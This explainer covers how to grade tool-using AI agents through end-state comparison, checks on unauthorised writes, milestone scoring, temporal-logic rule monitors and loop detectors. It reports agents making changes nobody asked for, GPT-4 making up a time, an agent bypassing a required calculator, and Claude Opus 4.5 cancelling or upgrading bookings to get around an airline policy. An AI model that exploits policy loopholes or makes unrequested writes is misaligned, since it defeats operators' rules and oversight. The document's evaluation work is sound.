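3. Run a reference solution on a fresh copy of the same database, or write the expected rows by hand.
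4. Remove differences that don't matter.
5. Compare the two databases and list the remaining differences by field.

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with 165 retail and airline tasks, compares the final database with an annotated goal, according to the overview in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026). Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, describe τ-bench as requiring a single predetermined sequence of actions, but a comparison of databases is more lenient than that. The agent can look things up in any order and correct its own mistakes, as long as the final rows agree. Thinkingbox, the benchmark in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), also compares end states on all of its 507 business tasks and doesn't require a particular sequence.

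Removing the differences that don't matter takes the most care. The database generates a new identifier for each refund, so the agent's refund may be R-88 and the reference refund R-91. The grader should pair the refunds by their other fields, then replace both identifiers with the same placeholder everywhere. If it deleted the identifiers instead, it would lose the link between a refund and any ledger entry that refers to it. Timestamps need similar treatment unless the test environment freezes the clock.

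Most tables have no meaningful order, so the grader should ignore the order of their rows, though order does matter in some lists, such as the flights of a journey. The grader must still count the rows. If it masks the identifiers and then stores the rows as a set, two refunds that differ only in their identifiers become one, and an agent that refunded the customer twice passes.

Several end states can also be correct. A request for "any morning flight under 200 euros" may have three valid bookings, so the designer has to store all three or write a condition that covers them. Free text varies even more. Lu and colleagues give each column its own rule, such as an exact match for a phone number and approximate word overlap for the text of a message. They combine the column scores with a geometric mean, so the whole row scores zero if the phone number does.

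### Changes nobody asked for

Some graders check only a few conditions on the end state instead of comparing all of it. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench, let each task choose from five kinds of check:

- a comparison of databases
- assertions about the end state
- assertions in natural language about the conversation
- a check that the agent gave the user certain information
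- a check that every call in the reference solution occurs in the log

The telecom tasks use only assertions about the end state. For example, a task can start with the customer's phone in airplane mode, and the run passes if the phone has service at the end. This suits troubleshooting, where many different sequences of steps can fix the phone. But the run would still pass if the agent had also changed the customer's plan, unless another assertion checked the plan.

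Such damage is easy to miss. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), three models caused damage 20 times on one task about a change request. In 18 of those cases, they left the request's status alone and changed something else, such as its description or closing notes. The environment's own checker scored all 18 as successes, but a comparison of the whole state showed the damage.

AppWorld tests the end state to check whether the agent completed the task and whether it made unintended changes. Its 750 tasks involve nine simulated apps, which agents operate by writing code.

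*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks that measures unwanted changes directly. Its grader takes the successful writes from the log and replays them on the initial state to see whether the agent reached the goal. It then computes

unauthorised writes = *W* \ (*A* ∪ *B*)

where *W* is the set of writes the agent made, *A* the writes the task authorises, and *B* a short list of bookkeeping changes, such as marking an email as read when the agent replies to it. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply but also added a comment to a linked ticket, which nobody had asked for.

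Across all tasks, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal included unauthorised writes. That figure is a little misleading because it includes ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask a question before writing anything and the goal counts as met automatically. Without those tasks, the share is 4.1%. Models differ widely with either way of counting goals. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of all runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

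People don't always agree on what a request authorises. Three annotators judged 106 writes without seeing the grader's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and the majority agreed with the grader on 72 of those. Some evaluators might accept the ticket comment as helpful. Counting only changes visible to outsiders lowers the overall rate of unauthorised writes from 15.2% to 7.6%.

The comparison should cover more than the rows. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also compares permissions, settings and data retention rules. Before the experiment, the researchers injected known damage into every database system to confirm that the comparison detected it.

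The grader needs the log to detect a change that the agent made and then reversed, or private data that the agent read without permission, because even the most thorough comparison of results can't show either.

### Ways of comparing steps

The strictest method requires the agent's calls to match the reference exactly, in the same order and with no extra calls, but most graders use a looser method.

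A grader can list required and forbidden tools. A working example in Microsoft's *Grader* documentation can also require calls to have certain arguments and follow a relative order. The order check allows other calls in between, so the extra policy lookup would pass.

The details of such a grader can produce wrong verdicts:

- Tool names are search patterns. A requirement to call "refund" also matches get_refund_policy, so an agent that only read the policy would satisfy it. The pattern has to specify the exact name.
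- Only text arguments can match. If the log stores the amount as the number 40, a requirement on the amount always fails and a ban on certain amounts never takes effect.
- The order check matches a call when the agent makes it, before the result arrives. An identity check that came back "no match" still counts as a check.

Other methods give a score instead of a verdict. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, use three:

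- **Set overlap (F1)** ignores order. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- **Longest common subsequence** is the longest series of calls that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by that of the longer list gives the score.
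- **Prefix match** measures how much of the reference the agent followed before it first deviated, with more weight on early steps.

Ouajdi and colleagues report these scores separately from answer quality, because several sequences can solve the same task. The two can differ widely. Two of their trained models had an F1 of 0.57 but matched fewer than 10% of the numbers in the reference answers, though the comparison was strict about the order of the numbers.

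### Milestones and minefields

ToolSandbox, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues with 1,032 scenarios, combines checks on calls with checks on the database. Its milestones are events that must happen, and some milestones can be required to come before others. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The agent has to turn the service on and look up the contact, in either order, then call the messaging tool. The database must then contain a message with the right number and roughly the right text.

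The grader gives each milestone a similarity score between 0 and 1 for every turn of the conversation. It then looks for the assignment of milestones to turns that keeps the milestones in the required order and has the highest average score.

Minefields are events that must not happen. The final score is

score = *M* × *I*

where *M* is the average for the milestones, and *I* is 1 if no minefield event occurred and 0 otherwise. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. GPT-4 made up a time and used it in a calculation, which set the score to zero.

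Minefields can reward agents that do very little. Mistral-7B averaged 29.8 out of 100 over all scenarios but 76.8 on those with missing information, where GPT-4o scored 42.0. Lu and colleagues say the weaker models scored high because they failed to call tools at all.

### Scoring the refund run

The following table shows scores for three versions of the refund run. One has the harmless extra lookup, one skips the identity check, and one does the check only after paying the refund. Suppose the customer is genuine in all three and the check writes nothing to the database. The prefix match gives the reference steps weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The ToolSandbox score uses one milestone per reference call, and the identity check and order lookup can come in either order before the refund.

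| Method | Extra lookup | No identity check | Check after refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | pass | pass | pass |
| Exact sequence | fail | fail | fail |
| All four tools required | pass | fail | pass |
| No forbidden tool, such as delete_order | pass | pass | pass |
| Refund call has the right order and amount | pass | pass | pass |
| Four calls in order, extras allowed | pass | fail | fail |
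| Set overlap (F1) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Longest common subsequence | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Prefix match | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ToolSandbox milestones | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Only the first run, which made a harmless extra call, is acceptable. Checking the end state can't distinguish it from the other two, and requiring the exact sequence of calls rejects all three. F1 gives a perfect score to the run that paid before checking. It also scores the first run only 0.03 higher than the run that skipped the identity check, so no sensible threshold would separate those two.

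Only the call-order check that allows extra calls gives the right verdict on all three, but it is still too strict. It would fail an agent that looked up the customer's order before checking their identity, which may be harmless. Requiring only that the identity check come before the refund would fix this.

The milestone scores rank the runs correctly, but a pass threshold can hide the differences between them. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows earlier work in counting a ToolSandbox run as a success if its score exceeds 0.55. All three refund runs would pass under that rule. A grader should therefore require the identity check for a pass, whatever the run's average score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ToolSandbox doesn't cover mandatory confirmation or authentication.

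Wasted calls matter for cost and speed, but evaluators can report them separately. Kim and colleagues measure efficiency as the share of the collected evidence that the answer needed. The run with the extra lookup would score 4/5 on this measure if the answer didn't need the policy. They use a model to identify the necessary evidence, so the measure isn't purely programmatic.

### The airline loophole

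Checking only the result doesn't always protect an agent that finds an unexpected solution. In the airline section of τ²-bench, the policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and some tasks expect the agent to refuse such a change. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes two ways in which the model got around the rule:

- It cancelled the booking and made a new one with the dates the customer wanted, on the grounds that this was not a "modification".
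- It upgraded the customer to a higher cabin class, which the policy allowed even for basic economy, and then changed the flights, which the policy allowed for the higher class. In some cases, it could downgrade the booking again afterwards.

The customer got the new flights, and the run failed because the grader expected a refusal.

Anthropic has described the behaviour in different ways. A blog post by dave-engineer (2025), *claude opus 4.5 system card*, quotes the launch announcement, which called the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)". The system card is more critical and describes the behaviour as a way to reach an outcome the policy was meant to prevent. Anthropic's guide to evaluations cites the case as a creative solution that a fixed test can't recognise.

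But a more flexible check on the steps wouldn't have helped, because end-state grading already accepts different routes to the expected state, and the agent reached a different state. The grader correctly found that the booking had changed. At least for the upgrade, the fault was in the task: the written policy allowed each step, but the expected result was written as if it didn't. The cancellation is harder to judge because it depends on whether the policy allowed that booking to be cancelled.

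A designer should either add the upgrade's end state to the accepted ones or, if the aim is to prevent the upgrade, say so in the policy. When Anthropic stated that the aim was to prevent any route to a change, the model stopped using the loopholes. With that wording, a changed booking would be a fair reason to fail the run.

Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose only from 70% to 77.4%. The corrections fixed several faults in the tasks and their grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the rise. Anthropic advised against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

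It also had an interest in finding faults that lowered its own model's score, but others have found many problems in these tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the first τ-bench lists known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The current version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026, according to Barres. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, included community fixes for the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

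### When to require a step

The best default is to grade the result, including any unwanted changes, and to require a step only where leaving it out is itself a fault. Three kinds of step commonly qualify:

| Step | Why the end state isn't enough | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The refund looks the same whether or not the agent checked | A successful check of this customer before the refund |
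| Consent | A cancellation looks the same whether or not the customer agreed | The customer's agreement to this cancellation, after the agent explained it and before it acted |
| Safeguard before an irreversible action | A deletion looks the same whether or not anyone approved it | An approval or a working backup before the deletion |

The requirement should describe what has to be true, and name a tool only if no other will do. If the shop can verify customers by email or by telephone, either should pass. Consent is easy to check when the customer presses a button that the harness records, but if the customer answers in free text, a model judge or a person may have to decide whether a reply like "fine, I suppose" counts as consent.

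Anthropic's guide warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, but its sample test for a refund agent requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 and send a confirmation. The test should require the identity check, but the other two calls are less necessary because a grader could check the end state for the refund, its amount and the sent message.

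For irreversible actions, the grader should also check failed attempts. If an agent tries to delete a customer database but lacks permission, the end state is unchanged, yet the same agent with more access would destroy the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* therefore counts destructive commands whether or not they succeed, and separately records whether any data was still missing after an attempt to restore it.

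## How are rules about the order of steps enforced, such as no tool call after the final answer?

Suppose the Orvane agent enters two revenue figures from memory into its calculator, answers "13.5% [F-25]", and only then searches for the filing. The answer is correct, and the tool results contain both figures and the filing's identifier, so a grader that searches the whole log without regard to order would pass this run. The rule "no tool call after the final answer" would fail it because the search came too late for the evidence to influence the answer.

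### A state machine for one request

A state machine is a program that is always in one of a few states and moves between them according to the events it reads. The one below has four states: working, waiting for results, finished and violation. It enforces four rules:

1. Every tool result belongs to an earlier call that has no result yet.
2. The agent gives no final answer while a call is pending.
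3. The agent gives exactly one final answer per request.
4. The agent makes no tool call after that answer.

The machine starts in "working" when the request arrives, and it keeps a list of pending calls. Each cell shows what happens next, with the broken rule in brackets:

| State | Tool call | Tool result | Final answer | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | waiting | violation (1) | finished | violation (3) |
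| Waiting | waiting | working if no other call is pending, otherwise waiting; violation (1) if the call isn't on the list | violation (2) | violation (3) |
| Finished | violation (4) | violation (1) | violation (3) | pass |

The machine never leaves "violation". Here it reads the original Orvane log and the one with the late search:

| Event | Original run | State | Late search | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
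| 1 | request | working | request | working |
| 2 | call c1, search | waiting | call c1, calculator | waiting |
| 3 | result c1 | working | result c1 | working |
| 4 | call c2, calculator | waiting | final answer | finished |
| 5 | result c2 | working | call c2, search | violation (4) |
| 6 | final answer | finished | result c2 | violation (4) |

The agent doesn't produce tool results, so a breach of rule 1 usually points to a fault in the harness, and the grader should return no verdict. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a rule checker, ContrAgent, that separates environment faults from agent faults. Each of its rules has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep. If the assumption fails, the checker reports a fault in the environment rather than a violation by the agent.

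### An action and an answer in the same output

Some models write a tool call and a final answer in the same output. If the harness accepts the answer and drops the call, the log contains only a request and an answer. That log breaks none of the four rules, so the state machine passes it.

Gurram's harness set no stop sequence (text that makes the model stop writing), and its parser gave priority to a final answer over an action. When a model wrote both together, the run ended before the action could execute. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs that proprietary models finished without a tool call in the experiment with swapped arguments. It is also why Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model outside that count, called tools much more often under native function calling, where the model returns its calls in a structured form.

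The dropped calls also made Gemini-2.0-Flash look robust. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, it seemed to reject 95% of the swapped arguments, but it had executed hardly any calls in which an argument could be swapped.

Gurram suggests native function calling, a stop sequence after each action, or a harness that rejects an answer following an unexecuted action. A grader can also detect the problem if the harness logs the model's raw output. The grader then reads the call first, moves to the "waiting" state, and flags the answer as a violation of rule 2.

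Text next to a tool call isn't always a final answer, though. An agent may write "Let me look that up" while it calls the search tool. The policies in τ²-bench forbid messages to the customer in the same turn as a tool call, and Xiao and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. The share of tasks that the model completed in all four attempts without breaking any rule was 0% in all three domains, but it rose to 59%, 26% and 19% when they left this rule out. Evaluators should report a formatting rule like this separately from rules such as an identity check, because a combined score can hide how well the agent follows the other rules.

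### Parallel calls and background jobs

An agent can request several calls at once, and their results may come back in any order. The list of pending calls handles this, but rules about order need more care. Suppose the agent must search before it calculates, and it requests both calls in one output, with the search logged first. A check on the order of calls passes, even though the agent wrote the calculator's arguments before seeing any search result.

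The rule should therefore require the search result to come before the calculator call. This only works if the log records each result as a separate event. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling...* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a log format for security tests. ContrAgent instead attaches each result to its call, so "next" there means the agent's next action.

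Much of the theory behind such rules also assumes that exactly one event happens at a time. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. A harness that follows this convention has to put parallel calls in some order, and no rule should depend on that order because it may be arbitrary.

Rules that count steps depend on what the log adapter treats as a step. Microsoft's grader can require a call within the first three steps, but one of its log adapters counts every model response as a step and another counts every agent turn. If a log has no turn markers, the grader treats the whole run as a single step, so the required call can appear anywhere in the run and still satisfy the rule. The grader also has an option called "final", which requires a certain call to be the last tool call but doesn't check whether that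 call came before the final answer.

Background jobs can finish after the final answer. Suppose the agent starts an export that takes an hour. If the tool immediately returns a job number, that number counts as the tool call's result, and the agent may answer "The export has started". The notice that the job has finished is a separate kind of event and can arrive after the answer without breaking a rule. A task that requires a finished export needs a rule that the notice must come before the answer.

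### Follow-up questions and incomplete logs

After the agent answers 13.5%, the user might ask, "And from 2023 to 2024?" The agent then has to search again, so it makes a tool call after a final answer. To allow this, the state machine needs one more transition, from "finished" back to "working" when a new request arrives.

The log must distinguish messages the user wrote from automatic notices that some harnesses insert as user messages. Otherwise, each notice would allow the agent to call tools again after its final answer. A clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the group or the subsidiary?", also needs its own event type because it ends the agent's turn without answering the request.

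If the Orvane log stops after line 5, either the agent gave no answer or the recording broke off. To distinguish these cases, the harness should write an event at the end of every run. If that event follows line 5, the agent broke rule 3. Otherwise, the grader can't determine whether it did. A call after the final answer still counts as a violation in an incomplete log, because nothing in the missing part could undo it.

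### Writing the rules as formulas

Building a table of states by hand for every rule is slow. Evaluators can write the rule as a formula in temporal logic instead, and a program will turn it into a state machine. According to a survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic is now the dominant language for specifying how agents must behave. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
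|---|---|
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later event ("always") |
| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later event ("eventually") |
| X *p* | there is a next event, and *p* is true there |
| *p* U *q* | *q* happens eventually, and *p* is true until then |
| *p* W *q* | the same, but *q* may never happen, in which case *p* stays true |

The rule against calls after the final answer is

G(answer → G ¬call)

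or, in words, "it is always the case that once there is an answer, there is never a call". To allow follow-up questions, the second part becomes "no call until the next request, if there is one":

G(answer → (¬call W request))

A rule that one step comes before another has a similar form. For example, ¬calculator W search means the agent doesn't use the calculator until it has searched.

The formula ¬refund U identity-check requires the identity check to happen at some point, so it fails an agent that correctly declines a refund without checking anyone's identity. Replacing U with W lets that agent pass. AgentLTL, the rule language by Elkoussy and Perez, has a ready-made test called Before, which is false if either of the two calls is missing. Before also compares only the first call of each kind, so it would pass an agent that checks one customer's identity and then refunds a second customer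 without checking theirs.

Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic for programs in 1977, for runs that never end. A version for logs that end followed in 2013. Both use the same notation, but *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) points out that the same formula can behave very differently in each. For example, a log that has ended can violate "every call eventually gets a result", but an unfinished run cannot, because the result may still come.

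The operator X causes a problem at the end of a log. Someone might write the ban on a second answer as G(answer → X G ¬answer), but the original Orvane log fails this formula because no event follows its answer on line 6. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) defines a second operator, "weak next", which is true when there is no next event. Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a final state that repeats forever and contains no events, which also lets them use a standard checker designed for endless runs.

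### Rules from business processes

Companies were checking logs against rules like these long before language models. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) credits Pesic and van der Aalst with DECLARE, a language for describing business processes through rules about the order of activities. Elkoussy and Perez name DECLARE as a direct model for AgentLTL.

De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a ticket office with these rules:

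- The customer pays at most once.
- After paying, the customer must eventually get a ticket.
- The customer can't get a ticket before paying.
- If the customer pays, they must also accept the terms, before or after.
- The same registration can't have both a ticket and a cancellation.

Any sequence that follows these rules is acceptable. That suits agents, which often find valid routes that nobody has listed.

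Rules can conflict. If the customer pays and then cancels, the second rule requires a ticket and the last one forbids it. At that moment the customer hasn't definitely broken either rule, but can no longer satisfy both. De Giacomo and colleagues detect such conflicts immediately by building a single state machine for all the rules. Before it starts checking runs, ContrAgent looks for rules that contradict each other.

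### Which rules can a program judge during the run?

A monitor that reads the log while the agent is still working needs more than "pass" and "fail". De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts, depending on whether the rule is satisfied at the moment and whether that can still change. For three rules on the Orvane runs, these verdicts are:

| Moment | No call after the answer | Every call gets a result | At least one search |
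|---|---|---|---|
| After the request | satisfied so far | satisfied so far | violated so far |
| Original run, after the search call | satisfied so far | violated so far | satisfied for good |
| Original run, after the search result | satisfied so far | satisfied so far | satisfied for good |
| Late search, after the search call | violated for good | violated so far | satisfied for good |

A monitor should block a call only if the call would break a rule in a way that no later step could fix. ContrAgent checks each proposed call before the tool runs. If it blocks a call, it removes that call from the log it is checking and shows the agent which rule applies and, where possible, what to do instead.

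If a rule requires something to happen eventually, a monitor can't confirm a violation until the run ends. At that point, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything still outstanding and marks the rule as failed if the agent doesn't act. A deadline allows an earlier verdict. For example, if a confirmation must follow a refund within three calls, the monitor can detect a missing confirmation after the third call.

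Once an agent breaks a rule such as a ban, nothing later in the run can undo the violation, so a program can check for it either during the run or in the finished log. Xiao and colleagues prove that both methods find the same violations, as long as every possible violation of the rule shows up at a definite point and the environment has met its assumptions.

### Rules that pass because nothing triggered them

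The rule "no tool call after the final answer" passes if the agent never answers. Any rule of the form "whenever A happens, B must follow" also passes if A never happens. Researchers who study process logs call a rule that passes this way vacuously satisfied, and they call each event that triggers a rule an activation.

Vacuous passes, where a run passes only because the rule never applied, can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose a shop requires an identity check before any refund and tests an agent on 100 requests. The agent issues refunds in 8 runs and skips the check in 2 of those. It follows the rule in 98% of all runs, but in only 75% of the runs where the rule applied.

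Reporting only violations doesn't show whether a rule was ever activated. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes a violation ratio, the share of activations that broke the rule. By convention the ratio is 0 when there were no activations, so a 0 can mean either that every activation satisfied the rule or that there were none. *Discriminative Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) treats vacuous satisfaction as a third outcome beside satisfaction and violation. A grader should do the same, or at least report the number of activations. If a task requires the triggering event, the grader needs a separate rule to check that it occurred, just as rule 3 requires an answer.

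### AgentLTL's compliance score

AgentLTL, which Elkoussy and Perez presented in July 2026, turns a set of rules into a score. These rules, called constraints, combine temporal operators with tests on individual calls, such as whether the agent called a tool with certain arguments. They can also range over values in the log, as in "for every file that the agent opens, it must eventually close that file".

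Each constraint has a weight, and the compliance score is

*C* = 1 − (total weight of the violated constraints) / (total weight of all constraints)

Elkoussy and Perez generate the constraints from a reference run and sort them into six layers. The last column shows how the layers might apply to the Orvane task:

| Layer | What it checks | Weight | Orvane constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The agent took the right branch and not the forbidden one | 2.0 | none |
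| L2 | Arguments that come directly from the request | 1.5 | the search names Orvane and both years |
| L3 | The order of the whole sequence | 4.0 | search, then calculator |
| L4 | The order of pairs of calls | 3.0 | search before calculator |
| L5 | The number of calls to each tool | 3.0 | one search; one calculator call |
| L6 | Exact arguments, including values from earlier results | 1.0 | the right figures in the calculator |

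L5 has two constraints here, so the total weight is 15.5. The run with the late search makes the right calls in the wrong order. It violates L3 and L4, with a combined weight of 7, and scores 1 − 7/15.5 = 0.55. An agent that searches first but then enters wrong figures into its calculator violates only L6 and scores 0.94.

The run with the correct answer therefore scores much lower than the one with the wrong answer. Elkoussy and Perez partly intend this, because they want to measure whether the agent followed the procedure, and they give L6 a low weight so that one arithmetic error doesn't ruin the score. But L3 and L4 also both penalise the same mistake. The score is useful for finding out what went wrong, but it shouldn't replace a check of the answer.

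### What happens when a monitor intervenes?

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of artificial workflow, such as loops and branches, that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools had names like tool_a and did simple arithmetic, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

- **No intervention:** the program scores the finished log.
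- **Warning:** the monitor blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent. If the agent immediately repeats the identical call, the monitor lets it through.
- **Termination:** the monitor also blocks such calls, but ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

The table shows the compliance score, followed by the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No intervention | Warning | Termination |
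|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.62 / 32.5% | 0.72 / 30.0% | 0.62 / 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.79 / 50.8% | 0.96 / 91.1% | 0.88 / 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 / 43.3% | 0.83 / 40.3% | 0.80 / 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.60 / 55.6% | 0.87 / 78.6% | 0.53 / 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.91 / 98.9% | 0.90 / 84.2% | 0.94 / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.74 / 94.4% | 0.82 / 71.1% | 0.74 / 64.4% |
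| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.83 / 82.8% | 0.89 / 76.7% | 0.72 / 59.7% |

Warnings improved compliance for five of the seven models. They lowered accuracy for five of the seven, although Elkoussy and Perez write that warnings helped most models on accuracy. Average accuracy rose by about 2 points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Termination lowered the accuracy of every model.

The models repeated a blocked call in only about 2% of some 135,000 interventions, so such repeats don't explain the lost accuracy. A better explanation is that many violations were harmless. Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly in 94.4% of runs but satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the whole sequence. The arithmetic tools always return the same result for the same input, so the order of independent calls often doesn't affect the answer. Warnings also led to extra calls, about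 six per run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and some agents may have reached the limit of 20 to 60 calls.

Compliance didn't guarantee correct answers either. On one workflow, where the agent had to select items from a list and process them, Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 0.965 for compliance but answered only 6.7% of tasks correctly.

ContrAgent had much better results on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written policy permits some requests and forbids others. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains:

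| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The experiments differ in many ways, but the kind of rule probably explains much of the contrast. ContrAgent's rules came from a policy about what the agent may do, while AgentLTL's came from one reference run and included the exact order of its steps. A monitor should therefore block calls only to enforce real requirements. Xiao and colleagues also have an interest in good results, since two of the three work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

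### The cost of rules and the danger of stopping midway

Elkoussy and Perez could generate their constraints automatically because they had a reference run for every task. In most real applications, experts have to write the rules, and a badly written rule fails good runs every time. A fixed set of rules also can't adapt when, for example, an empty search result makes the next step unnecessary.

Language models can draft the rules. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), extracts them from the agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools. It caught, for example, an agent bypassing a calculator it was required to use. But generated rules can be too strict. When Fu and colleagues had a model write 956 rules for 200 tasks, they revised 128 of them (13%), mainly because those rules forbade acceptable behaviour. They only spot-checked the rules, so some of the others may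 also be too strict.

Some rules also need information that isn't in the log. For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues used only the 37 policy rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out those that depend on facts in the database.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. Suppose an agent moves a customer's booking by cancelling the old flight and then reserving a new one. If the monitor ends the run after the cancellation, the customer has no flight. Elkoussy and Perez couldn't measure this harm in their experiment because its tools changed nothing.

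The safest time to enforce a rule is before the first step that the agent can't undo. In the flight example, the monitor should check the customer's identity, their consent and the new flight's availability before it allows the cancellation. If the agent breaks a rule after that, the monitor can block only that call and let the agent finish the booking another way, or hand the case to a person.

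## How does a grader detect that an agent is stuck in a loop?

An agent can follow every rule about the order of steps and still make no progress. Suppose the Orvane agent searches for "Orvane revenue 2023", gets "no results", and keeps sending the same search. Each repeat takes time and money and gives the agent no new information. A program can easily find repeated calls, but agents also repeat calls for good reasons, such as checking whether a job has finished.

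*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a loop if the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count. In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. The second and third searches counted as loops.

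### Looking up earlier steps

The detector needs four steps for each call in the log:

1. Normalise the call, so that spacing and the order of the arguments make no difference.
2. Combine the normalised call and its result into a signature.
3. Look for the same signature among all earlier steps of the run.
4. If it is there, mark the step as a repeat. Otherwise, store the signature.

The signature of step *t* is *x*ₜ = (*κ*(*a*ₜ), *o*ₜ), where *a*ₜ is the call, *κ* is the normalisation and *o*ₜ is the result. The step is a repeat if *x*ₜ = *x*ᵢ for some earlier step *i*. Chen and colleagues call a run with at least one repeat a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of such runs.

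The results have to match byte for byte, so the grader should first remove timestamps and other fields that change with every call, as it does when it compares end states.

A grader also needs a signature for malformed calls. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* also catches a model that keeps sending the same invalid JSON. These calls never run a tool, so the grader can use the harness's error message as the result.

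The grader should read the full log, not just the conversation the agent could see, because many harnesses replace older steps with a summary. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, 57.3% of runs contained a loop, but only 25.2% repeated a call that the agent could still see verbatim.

### Detectors that harnesses already use

Many harnesses try to detect loops during the run, and a grader can apply the same rules afterwards. The rules differ in whether they compare tool results, how far back they look, and how many repeats they allow.

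*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent with a loop detector that doesn't use the calls' results. The detector hashes each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the hashes of the 20 most recent calls, and reacts when the same hash appears three times. Bui added the detector after seeing agents repeat calls such as reading a file that didn't exist. A detector that doesn't use results can stop a call before the tool runs, but it can't distinguish a useless repeat from one that would have produced something new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter formula, which detects a loop as soon as any call recurs within a chosen number of steps.

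Other detectors require consecutive repeats. *Agent Stuck Detector*, from the coding-agent platform OpenHands, looks for the same call and result four times in a row, or three times if the result is an error. It also looks for two call–result pairs that alternate for six cycles. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reminds the agent after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failures. Any different call resets its count.

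### Four test logs

The following four logs test these rules. Only the first and last show an agent that is stuck.

- **Stuck search:** the agent sends the same search five times and gets "no results" every time.
- **Polling:** the agent starts an export and checks its status five times. The answer is "running" four times, then "finished".
- **Retry:** a search times out twice with the same error message. The agent sends it a third time and gets the filing.
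- **Alternation:** the agent opens filing F-24, then F-25, then F-24 again, until it has read each of them six times.

| Rule | Stuck search | Polling | Retry | Alternation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same call and result as any earlier step (Chen and colleagues) | flags call 2 | wrongly flags call 2 | wrongly flags call 2 | flags call 3 |
| Same call three times in the last 20 (Bui) | flags call 3 | wrongly flags call 3 | wrongly flags call 3 | flags call 5 |
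| Same call and result four times in a row (OpenHands) | flags call 4 | wrongly flags call 4 | no flag | misses it |
| Two pairs alternating for six cycles (OpenHands) | misses it | no flag | no flag | flags call 12 |
| Chen and colleagues' rule with limits for each tool | flags call 2 | no flag | no flag | flags call 3 |

Together, the two OpenHands rules are wrong only on polling, but they detect the alternation only after twelve calls. Bui's rule does the most damage on the retry log if it runs while the agent is working. OpenDev warns the agent and skips the flagged call, which in this log would have returned the filing.

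Polling is hard to tell apart from a stuck loop because the repeated calls and results are identical, even though the agent learns from each repeat that the job hasn't finished. Some harnesses therefore treat certain tools differently. OpenRouter exempts its built-in task tools from loop detection. OpenClaw's loop detection is off by default but includes a separate detector for known polling tools that make no progress, according to its *Tool-loop detection* documentation.

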